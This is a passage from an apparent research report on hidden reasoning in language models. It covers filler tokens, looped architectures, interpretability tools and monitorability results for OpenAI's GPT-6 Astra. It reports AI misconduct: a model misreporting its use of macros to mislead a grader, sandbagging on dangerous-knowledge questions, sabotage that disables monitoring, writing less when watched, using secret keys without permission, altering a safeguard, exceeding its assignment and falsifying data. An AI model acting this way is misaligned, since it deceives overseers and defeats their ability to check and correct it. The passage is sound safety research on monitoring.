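| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nested arithmetic | 46 | 57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Nested arithmetic | 35 | 33 |
| GLM-5 | Four-digit multiplication | 42 | 39 |

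The largest gain that Baherwani and colleagues measured, from 62% to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is less reliable. They couldn't insert filler into that model's replies themselves, so the replies they scored may not be representative.

Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel but adds no serial depth, as the theorems on padding show. Where filler helps, the model must be doing more parallel work or making better use of its existing layers. *Reading Between the Dots* compared DeepSeek V3's hidden states on the chained equations with and without filler. The intermediate results appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers, but filler spread them over more positions. When the model wrote out its steps, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler therefore seems to spread the computation of a single pass over more positions instead of replacing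 written steps, though the evidence is a visual comparison on one task.

Some of the benefit of filler tokens doesn't come from using them to work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler tokens in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before them, including the question, and the gain on multiplication remained when the prompt contained no examples. The type of filler also matters. On a task about computer code, a list of animals helped the same model more than Fibonacci numbers did.

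Small models may benefit for different reasons than large ones. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that adding tokens such as full stops and line breaks raised scores on multiple-choice tests by up to 12.4 percentage points, and smaller models tended to gain most. Greenblatt, by contrast, saw the large effects in the most capable models. Multiple-choice questions require less step-by-step work than his chains of facts, so the two results may not reflect the same ability.

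In Greenblatt's tests, repeating the question helped about as much as adding filler. A transformer reads from left to right, so it processes the first words of a question without access to the later ones. When it reaches a second copy, it can process those words with the whole question available. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested this on popular models and found an improvement in 47 of 70 tests and a decline in none. When Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 for the sum of two facts without giving it examples, repeating the question five times raised its score from 64.7% to 84.7%. The copies add no serial depth, so here too the model is making better use of the depth it has.

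A model can also produce filler itself. When Kimi K2.5 was told not to reason in words and shown examples with filler, it wrote its own in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, counting to 25 raised its score on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%. A monitor would detect a model counting for no reason, but ordinary text might work as filler too. Greenblatt considers the scores with filler more relevant for judging risk, because a model will usually have some tokens available for hidden work.

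So far, training hasn't made filler much more useful. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning on tasks where it could choose its own filler. The model came to use certain kinds more often, such as colours and fruits, but this gave no lasting advantage over answering directly.

### Training a model to skip the steps

Models can learn to solve problems without written steps if a developer removes the steps gradually during training. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained a model to write out its working. For 12 × 34, it would write 48 + 360 before the answer, 408. After each pass through the training data, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until none was left.

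GPT-2 Small, with only 12 layers, learned in this way to multiply nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing out the working, which takes about 246 tokens in full. When trained only on answers, it got 29% of four-digit multiplications right. The method reached its limit at eleven digits, where the model kept more than 70% accuracy with part of the working deleted but failed when all of it was deleted.

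Deng and colleagues added no layers, so their method taught the model to use its existing depth better. Multiplication suits this method because the partial products don't depend on one another, so the model can compute many of them in parallel. The method worked less well on school mathematics, where later steps more often depend on earlier results. Mistral 7B solved 38% of GSM8K problems after training on answers alone, 51% with the staged method and 68% with written working. Xu and colleagues applied the method to their small transformer and raised its limit from three planning steps to six, but only for puzzles with two roads.

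Developers have a commercial reason to train models to answer without written working, since the nine-digit multiplications ran 11 times as fast without it. After this training, a monitor would have less to read, but the model's calculated depth would be unchanged.

### How scores can mislead

These tests support Redwood Research's concern that scores depend on the testers' effort. GPT-5.4's limit of seven planning steps drops to five without examples in the prompt. Qwen3.5-397B usually gets more than 90% of four-digit multiplications right without reasoning, but its score fell to almost zero when the filler consisted of words such as the names of animals or colours. The model had produced long texts instead of short answers, so the score no longer measured its arithmetic.

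Fine-tuning can correct such problems, but it can also teach the model new skills. GPT-2, for example, couldn't multiply large numbers in one pass until Deng and colleagues trained it to. A score after heavy training therefore shows what a developer could get out of the architecture, while a score from prompting is closer to what the model can do now. For a model already in use, a small, fixed amount of fine-tuning seems a reasonable compromise, because it can teach the answer format without leaving much room to learn a new skill.

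A model might also deliberately underperform if it recognised the test. The test is poorly suited to detecting this, because it removes the written reasoning that might have revealed it. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers should make deliberate underperformance harder. But if the score jumped after a few examples, testers would still have to work out whether the model had been underperforming on purpose or had only just understood the task.

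### Do loops count as layers?

*Think Fast* (Gould et al., 2026) expresses no-CoT capability as a time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. It estimates that a model needs only about 1.3 times as many layers to double its horizon. If that figure is right, a model with twice as many layers would have a horizon about six times as long. But the paper expresses little confidence in the exact number, because its experiments with open models had several confounders. If the factor were 1.5 instead of 1.3, doubling the layers would make the horizon only about three times as long.

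Model size is one likely confounder in estimates of how depth affects hidden reasoning. By Redwood Research's fourth-root rule, an open model 1.3 times as deep typically has nearly three times as many active parameters. Deeper models may also be newer and have better pretraining, which Pachocki says improves hidden reasoning by itself. An estimate that doesn't separate these factors overestimates the effect of depth.

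This is especially important for looped models, which gain depth without gaining parameters. The Ouro experiments suggest that loops help more with chains of reasoning than with recall. A second loop might still help with chains of facts, because the model could return to a lower layer after retrieving the first fact. Balesni and colleagues' failed attempt to put facts in the right order suggests that a second loop won't always be enough.

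A controlled experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would train four models on the same data:

- one with 30 layers
- one that runs the same 30 layers twice, with a separate cache for each loop
- one with 60 separate layers
- one with 30 wider layers and as many parameters as the 60-layer model

The 30-layer, 60-layer, looped and wide models would all get the same examples and the same light fine-tuning. They would then answer chained questions without writing their reasoning, some with the facts in the prompt and some from memory. If the looped model matched the 60-layer model on both kinds of question, developers could count loops as layers when they estimate hidden reasoning. If it matched only when the facts were in the prompt, the 60-layer model's extra parameters would probably explain its advantage on questions answered from memory. If the wide model did as well as the 60-layer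 model while the looped model stayed close to the 30-layer model, the apparent benefit of more layers would mostly come from having more parameters.

Testing costs less with a single model that was trained with varying numbers of loops, as Huginn was. Testers can change the number of loops without changing the weights, which rules out differences in size and training data. They can't change the number of layers in an ordinary model without also changing its weights.

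## Attempts to read hidden reasoning

If a model does more of its reasoning in hidden states, overseers could try to read those states instead of the text. Interpretability, the field that studies what the numbers inside a model represent, has tools that turn some hidden states into words or even paragraphs. To make up for a less informative chain of thought, these tools would have to reveal plans that nobody knew to look for.

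### Decoding an unfinished state

The simplest tool is the logit lens. It takes the final step of a forward pass, which scores every token in the vocabulary, and applies it to an earlier hidden state:

scores = normalise(hidden state) × *W*

Here *W* is the matrix that the model applies after its final layer. If "Paris" gets the highest score at layer 20 of 36, the state at that layer already points to "Paris" as the next word.

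In an ordinary transformer, this works poorly in the middle layers, because training applies *W* only to the last state. Looped models trained with varying loop counts should suit the tool better. Huginn was trained with random loop counts, so its final step had to work on states from many depths. Ouro's training scored a prediction after every loop. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) describes a slight difference in how the two are decoded. A state from the end of an Ouro loop can go straight to the final step, while Huginn's states must first pass through its closing layers.

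In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) measured how often the plain logit lens gave the token the model then wrote. They used only eight prompts, but the differences are large.

| Model | Where they decoded the state | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer | Layers 8 to 40 of 64 | At most 9% |
| Huginn with 16 loops | Throughout the loops | 15% to 25% |
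| Ouro 2.6B | In the middle of a loop | 1% to 7% |
| Ouro 2.6B | At the end of a loop | 64% to 71% |

Training with varied loop counts made Huginn weakly decodable at every depth. Ouro was trained to be decodable at the end of each loop and is easy to decode there, but between those points it is no easier to decode than an ordinary model.

### Watching an answer change

*Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour student project, followed Huginn's answer to 732 + 359 through 32 loops. The leading candidate for the third digit was 0 up to loop 22, then changed to 9, which is correct. The project covered only a few prompts, but the example shows that this kind of decoding can identify the loop where a correction happens without revealing how the model made it.

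*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) found similar changes of answer in a more systematic study. Cui and Ye had a model answer multiple-choice questions in its hidden states and decoded the probability of each option at every step. At first, the probability was spread over several options, and then one took the lead. In 32% of cases, the model later dropped the leading option, usually switching to the correct answer from the wrong option closest to it in meaning. Accuracy in these cases was 34% higher than in the rest. When Cui and Ye replaced the wrong options with implausible ones, the period before one option took the lead became 54% shorter.

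The hidden steps therefore seem to weigh alternatives to some extent. But this method tracks only how strongly the model favours each option on a known list. It can show a switch from B to C, but not the fact or argument that caused it.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* looked for intermediate steps in Huginn and found little evidence of them. It used 67 problems like 2 × 3 + 1 that Huginn had answered correctly without writing out its working. If Huginn had solved them step by step, the intermediate result, 6, should have risen in the ranking before the answer, 7. But both rose quickly in the first few loops. Huginn got only 19% of the full problem set right, so it may have been too weak to show clear steps.

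The results also depended heavily on the decoder, so a monitor using the wrong one could mistake a calculation for noise. After the fourth layer of the looped block, the plain logit lens returned words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while decoding the same state through the closing layers returned digits. After the first layer, the plain lens returned digits and the closing layers returned general words such as "clarification".

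*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) describes an algorithm that searches more thoroughly by starting from a known solution, working backwards through the hidden steps, and checking whether each intermediate result appears among the most probable decoded tokens. This can help researchers confirm that a calculation took place, but a monitor looking for an unexpected plan has no known solution to start from.

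### Concepts a model is ready to express

A hidden state can hold a concept that isn't the next word, and the logit lens tends to miss it. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates what the remaining layers would do to a state before decoding it:

*J* = average over many texts of ∂(later state)/∂(current state)

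scores = *W* applied to (*J* × current state)

The derivative measures how each number in the later state would change if each number in the current one changed slightly. Averaging over texts keeps the effects that are consistent across contexts.

Gurnee and colleagues used this lens to identify the J-space, their name for a set of representations in Claude that the model is ready to put into words. According to Anthropic's summary, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more demanding abilities.

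This is encouraging for monitoring, because a secret plan would presumably need the same flexible use of concepts. But Anthropic also says that most of what the model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space. A learned bias like the one in the thyroid diagnoses might therefore never show up there.

Wang and Reid applied the lens to looped models. They gave one of them, Ouro, the sentence "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The decoded words were about footwear in the first loop and included "Italy" in the second. The prompt doesn't contain "Italy", so the lens revealed a real intermediate step.

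They also tested whether such concepts affect the answer, by replacing one concept with another inside the model. Making the replacement in loops two to four changed Ouro's answer as expected in 38% of trials, close to the 42% for the ordinary Qwen model. Making it only in the second loop worked in 21% of trials, partly because later loops recomputed the original concept from the prompt.

The lens needs careful fitting. When Wang and Reid used Ouro's final state as its target, it returned only punctuation for the first three loops. They had to use a separate lens for each loop to find the content. In Huginn, a lens worked only over about two loops.

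The lens also can't detect information the model isn't currently using, which is a more serious problem for monitoring. It measures a state's influence on the output, so it picks up almost nothing of what the model is keeping for later. When Wang and Reid asked models to remember lists of 20 words, the lens recovered an average of 0.7 to 2.4 words, depending on the model. They attribute this to the limits of the lens rather than of the models' memory. The lens might likewise miss a plan until the model starts to act on it.

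### Probes that read the wrong thing

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states to detect one property, such as whether an answer is unsafe. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) trained probes on Ouro to recognise unsafe answers and incorrect mathematics, and compared them with Ouro's own written verdicts. As the number of loops rose from one to eight, the verdicts generally improved, but the probes slowly got worse. The gap between the two therefore narrowed partly because the hidden states became harder to read.

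Chen and colleagues also inserted foreign concepts into Ouro's hidden states and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The model could identify the concepts mainly when they were inserted in the last loop. This fits Wang and Reid's finding that later loops tend to restore the original content, and it suggests that a looped model's own report is a poor guide to its earlier loops. Chen and colleagues call their work preliminary. They tested only the Ouro family, and half of the loop counts they tested exceeded the four used in Ouro's final training.

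Even a perfectly accurate probe may not be detecting the model's reasoning. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a looped model with 2.3 million parameters on a task in which the input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes detected the leak perfectly at every loop, but so did probes on the raw input and probes on the model before reinforcement learning, when it hadn't yet learned the task. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model was exploiting the leak. The result is weak evidence about larger models, but the same controls would be useful for any probe.

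### A hidden channel that mostly carries words

DiffusionGemma provides better evidence that people can read a hidden channel. The model passes mixtures of tokens between rounds, and Engels and colleagues tested how much of each mixture it needs. They kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and gave all the others equal probability, so that the others could no longer carry specific information. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Keeping only the eight most probable tokens worked equally well.

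They then used 800 user prompts to check what the remaining tokens were. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% were guesses at the final text, even in the first round. This count is generous because it includes any token that matches or resembles a final token up to ten positions away. The other tokens could still contain information useful to a monitor. Keeping the top eight tokens instead left many more unexplained in late rounds, when the model had usually settled on one word and the other seven were close to arbitrary.

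These results support the lower of DiffusionGemma's two calculated depths, but they depend on its hidden channel being built from word embeddings. Engels and colleagues warn that a different design, or a lot of reinforcement learning, could make the channel much more opaque. Coconut's hidden states, for example, don't have to resemble words.

### Turning hidden states into paragraphs

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe hidden states in full sentences. The method, developed at Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the model under study:

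1. The first copy receives a hidden state in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy reads only this description and tries to rebuild the original hidden state.
3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to a close reconstruction, and trains the second to reconstruct more accurately.

They measure success as

share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average state)

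with both errors squared. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

During tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the descriptions revealed reasoning that the model hadn't written down. The model had been told not to use macros in a program, but it used one and added a line saying it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader.

The method can also detect when a model suspects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to describe 50 hidden states from each of many Claude Opus 4.6 transcripts. On 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those tests the model never mentioned it in writing. The signs became more common when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and less common when they weakened it. But in a test about blackmail, the method found less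 suspicion than the model expressed in its text, partly because 50 states were a small sample of a long response.

The descriptions can be fluent but false, and they often mention details that aren't in the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check those details against the text, but they have no similar check for claims about what the model was thinking. They trust general themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens.

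The reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. The finished descriptions lost little when another model paraphrased them, so they probably don't rely on a hidden code. The method might still miss any information that a model can't put into words.

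Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Many transcripts from the attack on Hugging Face were millions of tokens long. For a 1,000-token answer from a four-loop model, describing the end of every loop would take about two million tokens. For now, the method is better suited to investigating selected passages than to constant monitoring.

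### Are looped models easier to read?

Some researchers expect looped models to be easier to read than ordinary models of the same depth, because training pushes each loop to end in a state that can be decoded. Wang and Reid's results support this for Ouro, and more weakly for Huginn. An ordinary model with 192 separate layers would have no such regular points to examine.

Redwood Research warns that opaque recurrence could quickly make chains of thought much harder to monitor. Looping a few times is a mild case, but *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes it as a step towards models that do more of their reasoning outside the text. The findings on mismatched decoders, declining probes and idle information suggest that current tools would recover only part of the reasoning that the text used to contain.

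One decoded word per loop conveys much less than a sentence of reasoning. When Ouro answered a similar question about Italy's old currency, the lens decoded both "Italy", which Ouro needed for the answer, and "euro", which Ouro later rejected. The decoded words alone don't show which one was rejected. Similarly, "delete" and "logs" could appear because a model plans to delete the logs or because it is recalling a rule against doing so, a difference that written reasoning normally makes clear.

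The hidden state also contains more information than its leading word. When Wang and Reid removed a single concept from Ouro's second loop, all 42 answers they checked stayed correct. When they removed the ten components that best accounted for each state, only six answers stayed correct. Removing ten random components had little effect.

Decoding more words from hidden reasoning reveals more of its content but doesn't recover the argument that connects them. *Latent Reasoning via Sentence Embedding Prediction* (2025) decoded a model's hidden steps into whole sentences. The sentences were easy to understand but often less coherent and rigorous than an ordinary chain of thought.

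It is unclear whether these tools will get weaker as models grow. The natural language autoencoder for Opus 4.6 reconstructed hidden states less accurately than the autoencoders for two smaller Claude models did, but its descriptions scored highest on four of five tests of informativeness. The three systems had different training budgets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

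A version of Engels and colleagues' experiment could test the optimistic view of looped models more directly. Researchers would replace the state at the end of each loop with a few words decoded from it and check whether the model still solved hard problems. If it did, they could reasonably treat the end of each loop as readable. If performance collapsed, the state must have contained something the words left out.

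## What companies have disclosed about their models

The experiments described so far mostly used open models or models the researchers trained themselves. Outsiders can't repeat most of them on the leading commercial models, because developers keep the weights secret and rarely describe the architecture. The public learns about those models from press reports, remarks by staff and the test results that companies choose to publish. There is a good deal of all three for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

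### A press report and a reply

The case began on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. According to Hashim, an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development" told the site that OpenAI was using recurrent depth, another name for looping. The Information also reported that OpenAI used the technique only in a limited form, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed it.

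Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra loops, and when Hashim's publication asked for details, OpenAI referred it back to his post. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible, which comes close to confirming that Astra loops. Pachocki also promised to share more about the architecture later.

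How much his figure rules out depends on what he counted. If he meant the longest chain of steps between readable tokens, Astra can't be passing its final hidden state from token to token or sharing one cache among its loops, because either would make the chain many times longer than GPT-4's. If he counted only the layers that run for a single token, Astra could still be sharing one cache among its loops.

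Redwood Research's estimate of ordinary growth also gives a factor of about two for the three and a half years since GPT-4, so Astra may be no deeper than an ordinary model of its generation.

### Fear of a precedent

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Pachocki's reply didn't fully reassure him. He worried that OpenAI might have trained Astra to use many loops and merely capped the number for now, and could raise the cap under competitive pressure. He and Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, also worried that other companies might respond with deeper loops of their own.

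Several of the experts Kahn cites worried more about what would follow Astra than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote, before Pachocki replied, that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

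These fears are compatible with Pachocki's figure, because a model only slightly deeper than its predecessors can still make it more acceptable to build much deeper ones. But the experts were predicting how companies would behave, so no test of Astra could confirm or refute their predictions.

A looped model still produces a token at the end of each forward pass, so it can write a chain of thought, and OpenAI has published excerpts from Astra's. In coverage of the technique, Kahn incorrectly wrote that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer.

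Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had helped write the 2025 paper that asked developers to report how monitorable their models are. OpenAI reported this for Astra, and the results were worse than for its predecessor.

### Tests in which nobody asked Astra to hide anything

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published with the model on 3 September, describes the model's safety tests. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite from *Monitoring Monitorability*, using Sol as the monitor. One version of the monitor saw the chain of thought but not the actions or answers, another saw only the actions and answers, and a third saw everything.

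When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed for longer texts. It also did worse on Astra at most lengths when it saw everything. It did better on Astra when it saw only actions and answers.

Most of the drop came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, were more often empty or nearly empty, and often left out the evidence the monitor needed. In three of the tests, the gap mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length. The gap remained in a test of destructive actions and in a test of health questions that included a patient's opinion. In the health test, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. The thyroid experiment had a similar result.

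Comparing texts of equal length helps explain the drop, but it understates how much an overseer loses in practice. At the medium effort setting, Astra wrote much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

The better results for actions and answers are only partly encouraging. In two tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged a hint's influence more often. In a third, which involved leaking confidential figures, Astra scored better because it hid them more clumsily, and OpenAI found no sign that it was trying less hard to hide them. OpenAI traced the difference in two other tests mainly to the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

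### Control over the written reasoning

OpenAI also ran CoT-Control, the suite that tests whether a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought. The widely repeated figures of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra are correct but apply only to chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Longer ones are harder to control, so a single figure for all lengths would also reflect how long each model's chains of thought were.

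The improvement appeared on all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction. That matters because Van Deventer and colleagues found that skill at leaving things out is more worrying for monitoring than skill at changing style. In one of OpenAI's examples, the models had to answer a trivia question while thinking about something else. Sol thought about the question anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. But answering a trivia question takes little or no written reasoning, so this example doesn't show that Astra can conceal a long calculation.

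In March 2026, OpenAI treated models' weak control over their chains of thought as a safeguard in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Astra's results removed much of that reassurance within six months.

The table lists the main comparisons from the system card, including some by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra before its release.

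| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about its reasoning, 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught from the reasoning, when told to evade the monitor (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |
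| Flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks (OpenAI) | 73 | 34 |
| Attempts to attack a decoy server at the highest effort (OpenAI) | 59.6% | None |

### Tests in which Astra had to evade a monitor

In another set of tests, OpenAI told the models to do something forbidden without being noticed. One test combined an ordinary programming task with secret sabotage, such as disabling a monitoring system in a reconstruction of OpenAI's services. Astra got past monitors that read only its reasoning much more often than Sol did, especially when it had step-by-step instructions for the sabotage. It almost never got past a sensitive monitor, designed for the test, that also covered its actions. Astra sometimes avoided triggering the highest alert level, which pages the security team, in the monitoring system OpenAI uses in its daily work.

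Deliberate underperformance was harder to catch. OpenAI told both models to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also said to evade detection, a monitor looking specifically for this behaviour in Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra had deliberately got wrong. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring caught almost none from either model, even though it also had access to the answers. A wrong answer is less suspicious than an action such as deleting a database, because it could be an honest mistake. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

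This weakens other safety tests as well. In a separate experiment, Astra became less monitorable when OpenAI asked it to, but couldn't make itself more monitorable on request. A misaligned model could therefore influence the score meant to measure how well people can monitor it.

In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server, and a monitor that read only the reasoning detected every successful attack. When OpenAI also told Astra that such a monitor was in use, without telling it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor detected substantially fewer attacks. GPT-6 Sol, a weaker model that OpenAI released later in September, didn't react this way. A monitor that also read the actions detected every attack by either model.

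According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the worrying findings come largely from tests in which the company told Astra to evade monitoring. This caution is fair for the sabotage results, which measure what Astra can do more than what it is inclined to do. It applies less well to the system card as a whole, because monitorability also fell in the ordinary tests.

A later result raises doubts about whether showing monitors more information helps them. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI test, reported in a later OpenAI system card, in which a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not give the number of cases or explain the difference. A plausible guess is that the written reasoning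 made forbidden actions look justified. AISI also warned that models from the same family may share blind spots.

### No hidden messages found

OpenAI also looked for steganography, which is hiding real reasoning inside text that seems to be about something else. OpenAI gave Astra a programming task and a secret mathematics problem, and told it to hide the numerical answer in its code. The problems took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, so it presumably needed to reason in writing. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to everything always detected the extra mathematics.

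This is the most direct published test of the necessity argument on a leading model, and the result supported the argument. OpenAI infers that evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. That inference goes somewhat further than the test justifies, because the monitor was looking specifically for unrelated mathematics, and stray equations are easy to recognise. A model planning sabotage could write down useful information that looks innocent, such as which services a program depends on, and leave only a short incriminating step unwritten.

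The amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down matters a great deal for monitoring, and it has grown. OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, including ones that require an immediate numerical answer. AISI's time horizon in mathematics rose almost ninefold from Sol to Astra, though AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer customers a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, which makes the figure harder to check.

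Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test with a similar result. Astra's odds of doing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. For example, if Fable succeeded on half of some set of tasks, Astra would succeed on about 90% of them.

AISI could generally follow Astra's raw reasoning, although it was more compressed than Sol's and contained more phrases with no clear meaning. Most outside overseers see only a summary written by another model, and up to 80% of these summaries were missing in AISI's long simulated cyberattacks. For those overseers, the missing summaries could matter more than Astra's style.

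### Better behaviour, or fewer visible traces?

OpenAI released Astra despite these results because it judged the model to be better aligned than Sol. In the largest comparison, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to models, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn in a simulated environment. Its monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. The flagged behaviour included using a service's secret key without permission and changing a safeguard to get a requested update through. Neither model triggered the monitor's highest level, which is reserved for actions that seem to be part of a larger misaligned plan.

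The monitor that counted these flags is less effective on Astra, so the number could have fallen partly because the monitor missed more. In 9.6% of these cases, Astra also mentioned suspecting that it was being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model mentioned this suspicion, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. That exclusion may have missed some cases, because a less monitorable model may also suspect a test without writing it down.

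Tests that judge actions directly avoid the first problem. In the decoy-server test in the table, the models had to solve very hard hacking tasks and could take a forbidden shortcut. Sol tried to take it in more than half of the attempts, while Astra never did. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. However, Apollo had only three days, and Astra often wrote that it suspected a test, so Apollo doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

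AISI found no unprompted sabotage of safety research. But in simulated hacking exercises, Astra went beyond its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, and AISI doesn't know how much this affected Astra's actions.

There is fairly good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol in ordinary work. This evidence doesn't make up for the loss of monitorability, because monitoring is meant for cases where alignment tests were wrong.

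### Did looping cause the decline?

OpenAI wrote that it was "quite confident" that changes in architecture didn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that training hadn't directly graded the chain of thought. Control had risen especially during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. The rise was accompanied by better reasoning without a chain of thought. Tomek Korbak, who worked on the question at OpenAI, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence. Pachocki had said more broadly that monitoring could get harder in the future "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

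Redwood Research says the cause is unclear but the evidence is consistent with greater depth. Greater depth should reduce how much a model needs to write, and short or empty chains of thought account for most of the drop in OpenAI's ordinary tests. Depth is a weaker explanation for why Astra can write in alternating capitals for hundreds of words, or why it writes less when it has information that it is being monitored.

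A rough calculation based on the estimate in *Think Fast* suggests that doubling the depth would raise Sol's time horizon from 3.6 minutes to about 22, or to about 12 with the more cautious factor of 1.5. Doubling the depth could therefore explain much, but probably not all, of the increase to 30.9 minutes. Loops may also help less than the separate layers on which the estimate is based.

People outside OpenAI also don't know whether Astra is twice as deep as Sol. Pachocki compared OpenAI's frontier models with GPT-4, not with one another. If he was including Sol, either model could be up to four times as deep as the other without contradicting his statement.

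GPT-6 Sol scored 23.2% for control, not far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.1%, on the test where Astra scored 60.9%. If GPT-6 Sol loops as much as Astra does, looping alone can't explain Astra's score. If it doesn't loop, looping could explain the gap between them, but so could Astra's greater capability.

OpenAI published a fuller answer on 10 November, in a study that Pachocki wrote with 14 others, including Korbak. The study covers how well models can reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control the chain of thought. The researchers treat both abilities as imperfect signs of how hard a model will be to monitor. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over it. The researchers expect chains of thought to become harder to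 monitor as models grow more intelligent.

The study changes the dispute because OpenAI now accepts that architecture can strengthen the hidden reasoning that evasion may depend on. This doesn't contradict the system card, which ruled out architecture only as the cause of greater control. The study also partly supports Pachocki's September remark, since better pretraining and reinforcement learning would strengthen hidden reasoning even without loops. The study's summary doesn't give each factor's contribution to the difference between Sol and Astra.

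Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors, which is a reason for caution about these measures. It also describes earlier OpenAI research on an alternative, which is to use a smaller model that reasons at length in place of a larger one that writes little. The smaller model can sometimes match the larger one and is easier to monitor, but it takes more computation.

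OpenAI has since published figures on how well its successive base models predict text, according to the newsletter *AI #197*. Outsiders can use these to track one of the causes named in the study, but they still have no comparable figures for loops or depth.

### The researchers who left

OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety, around the start of October, before the November study appeared. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three denied leaking the story to The Information and wrote that it had undermined their own work on limits that several companies would agree on. They also wrote that the monitorability of frontier models was degrading.

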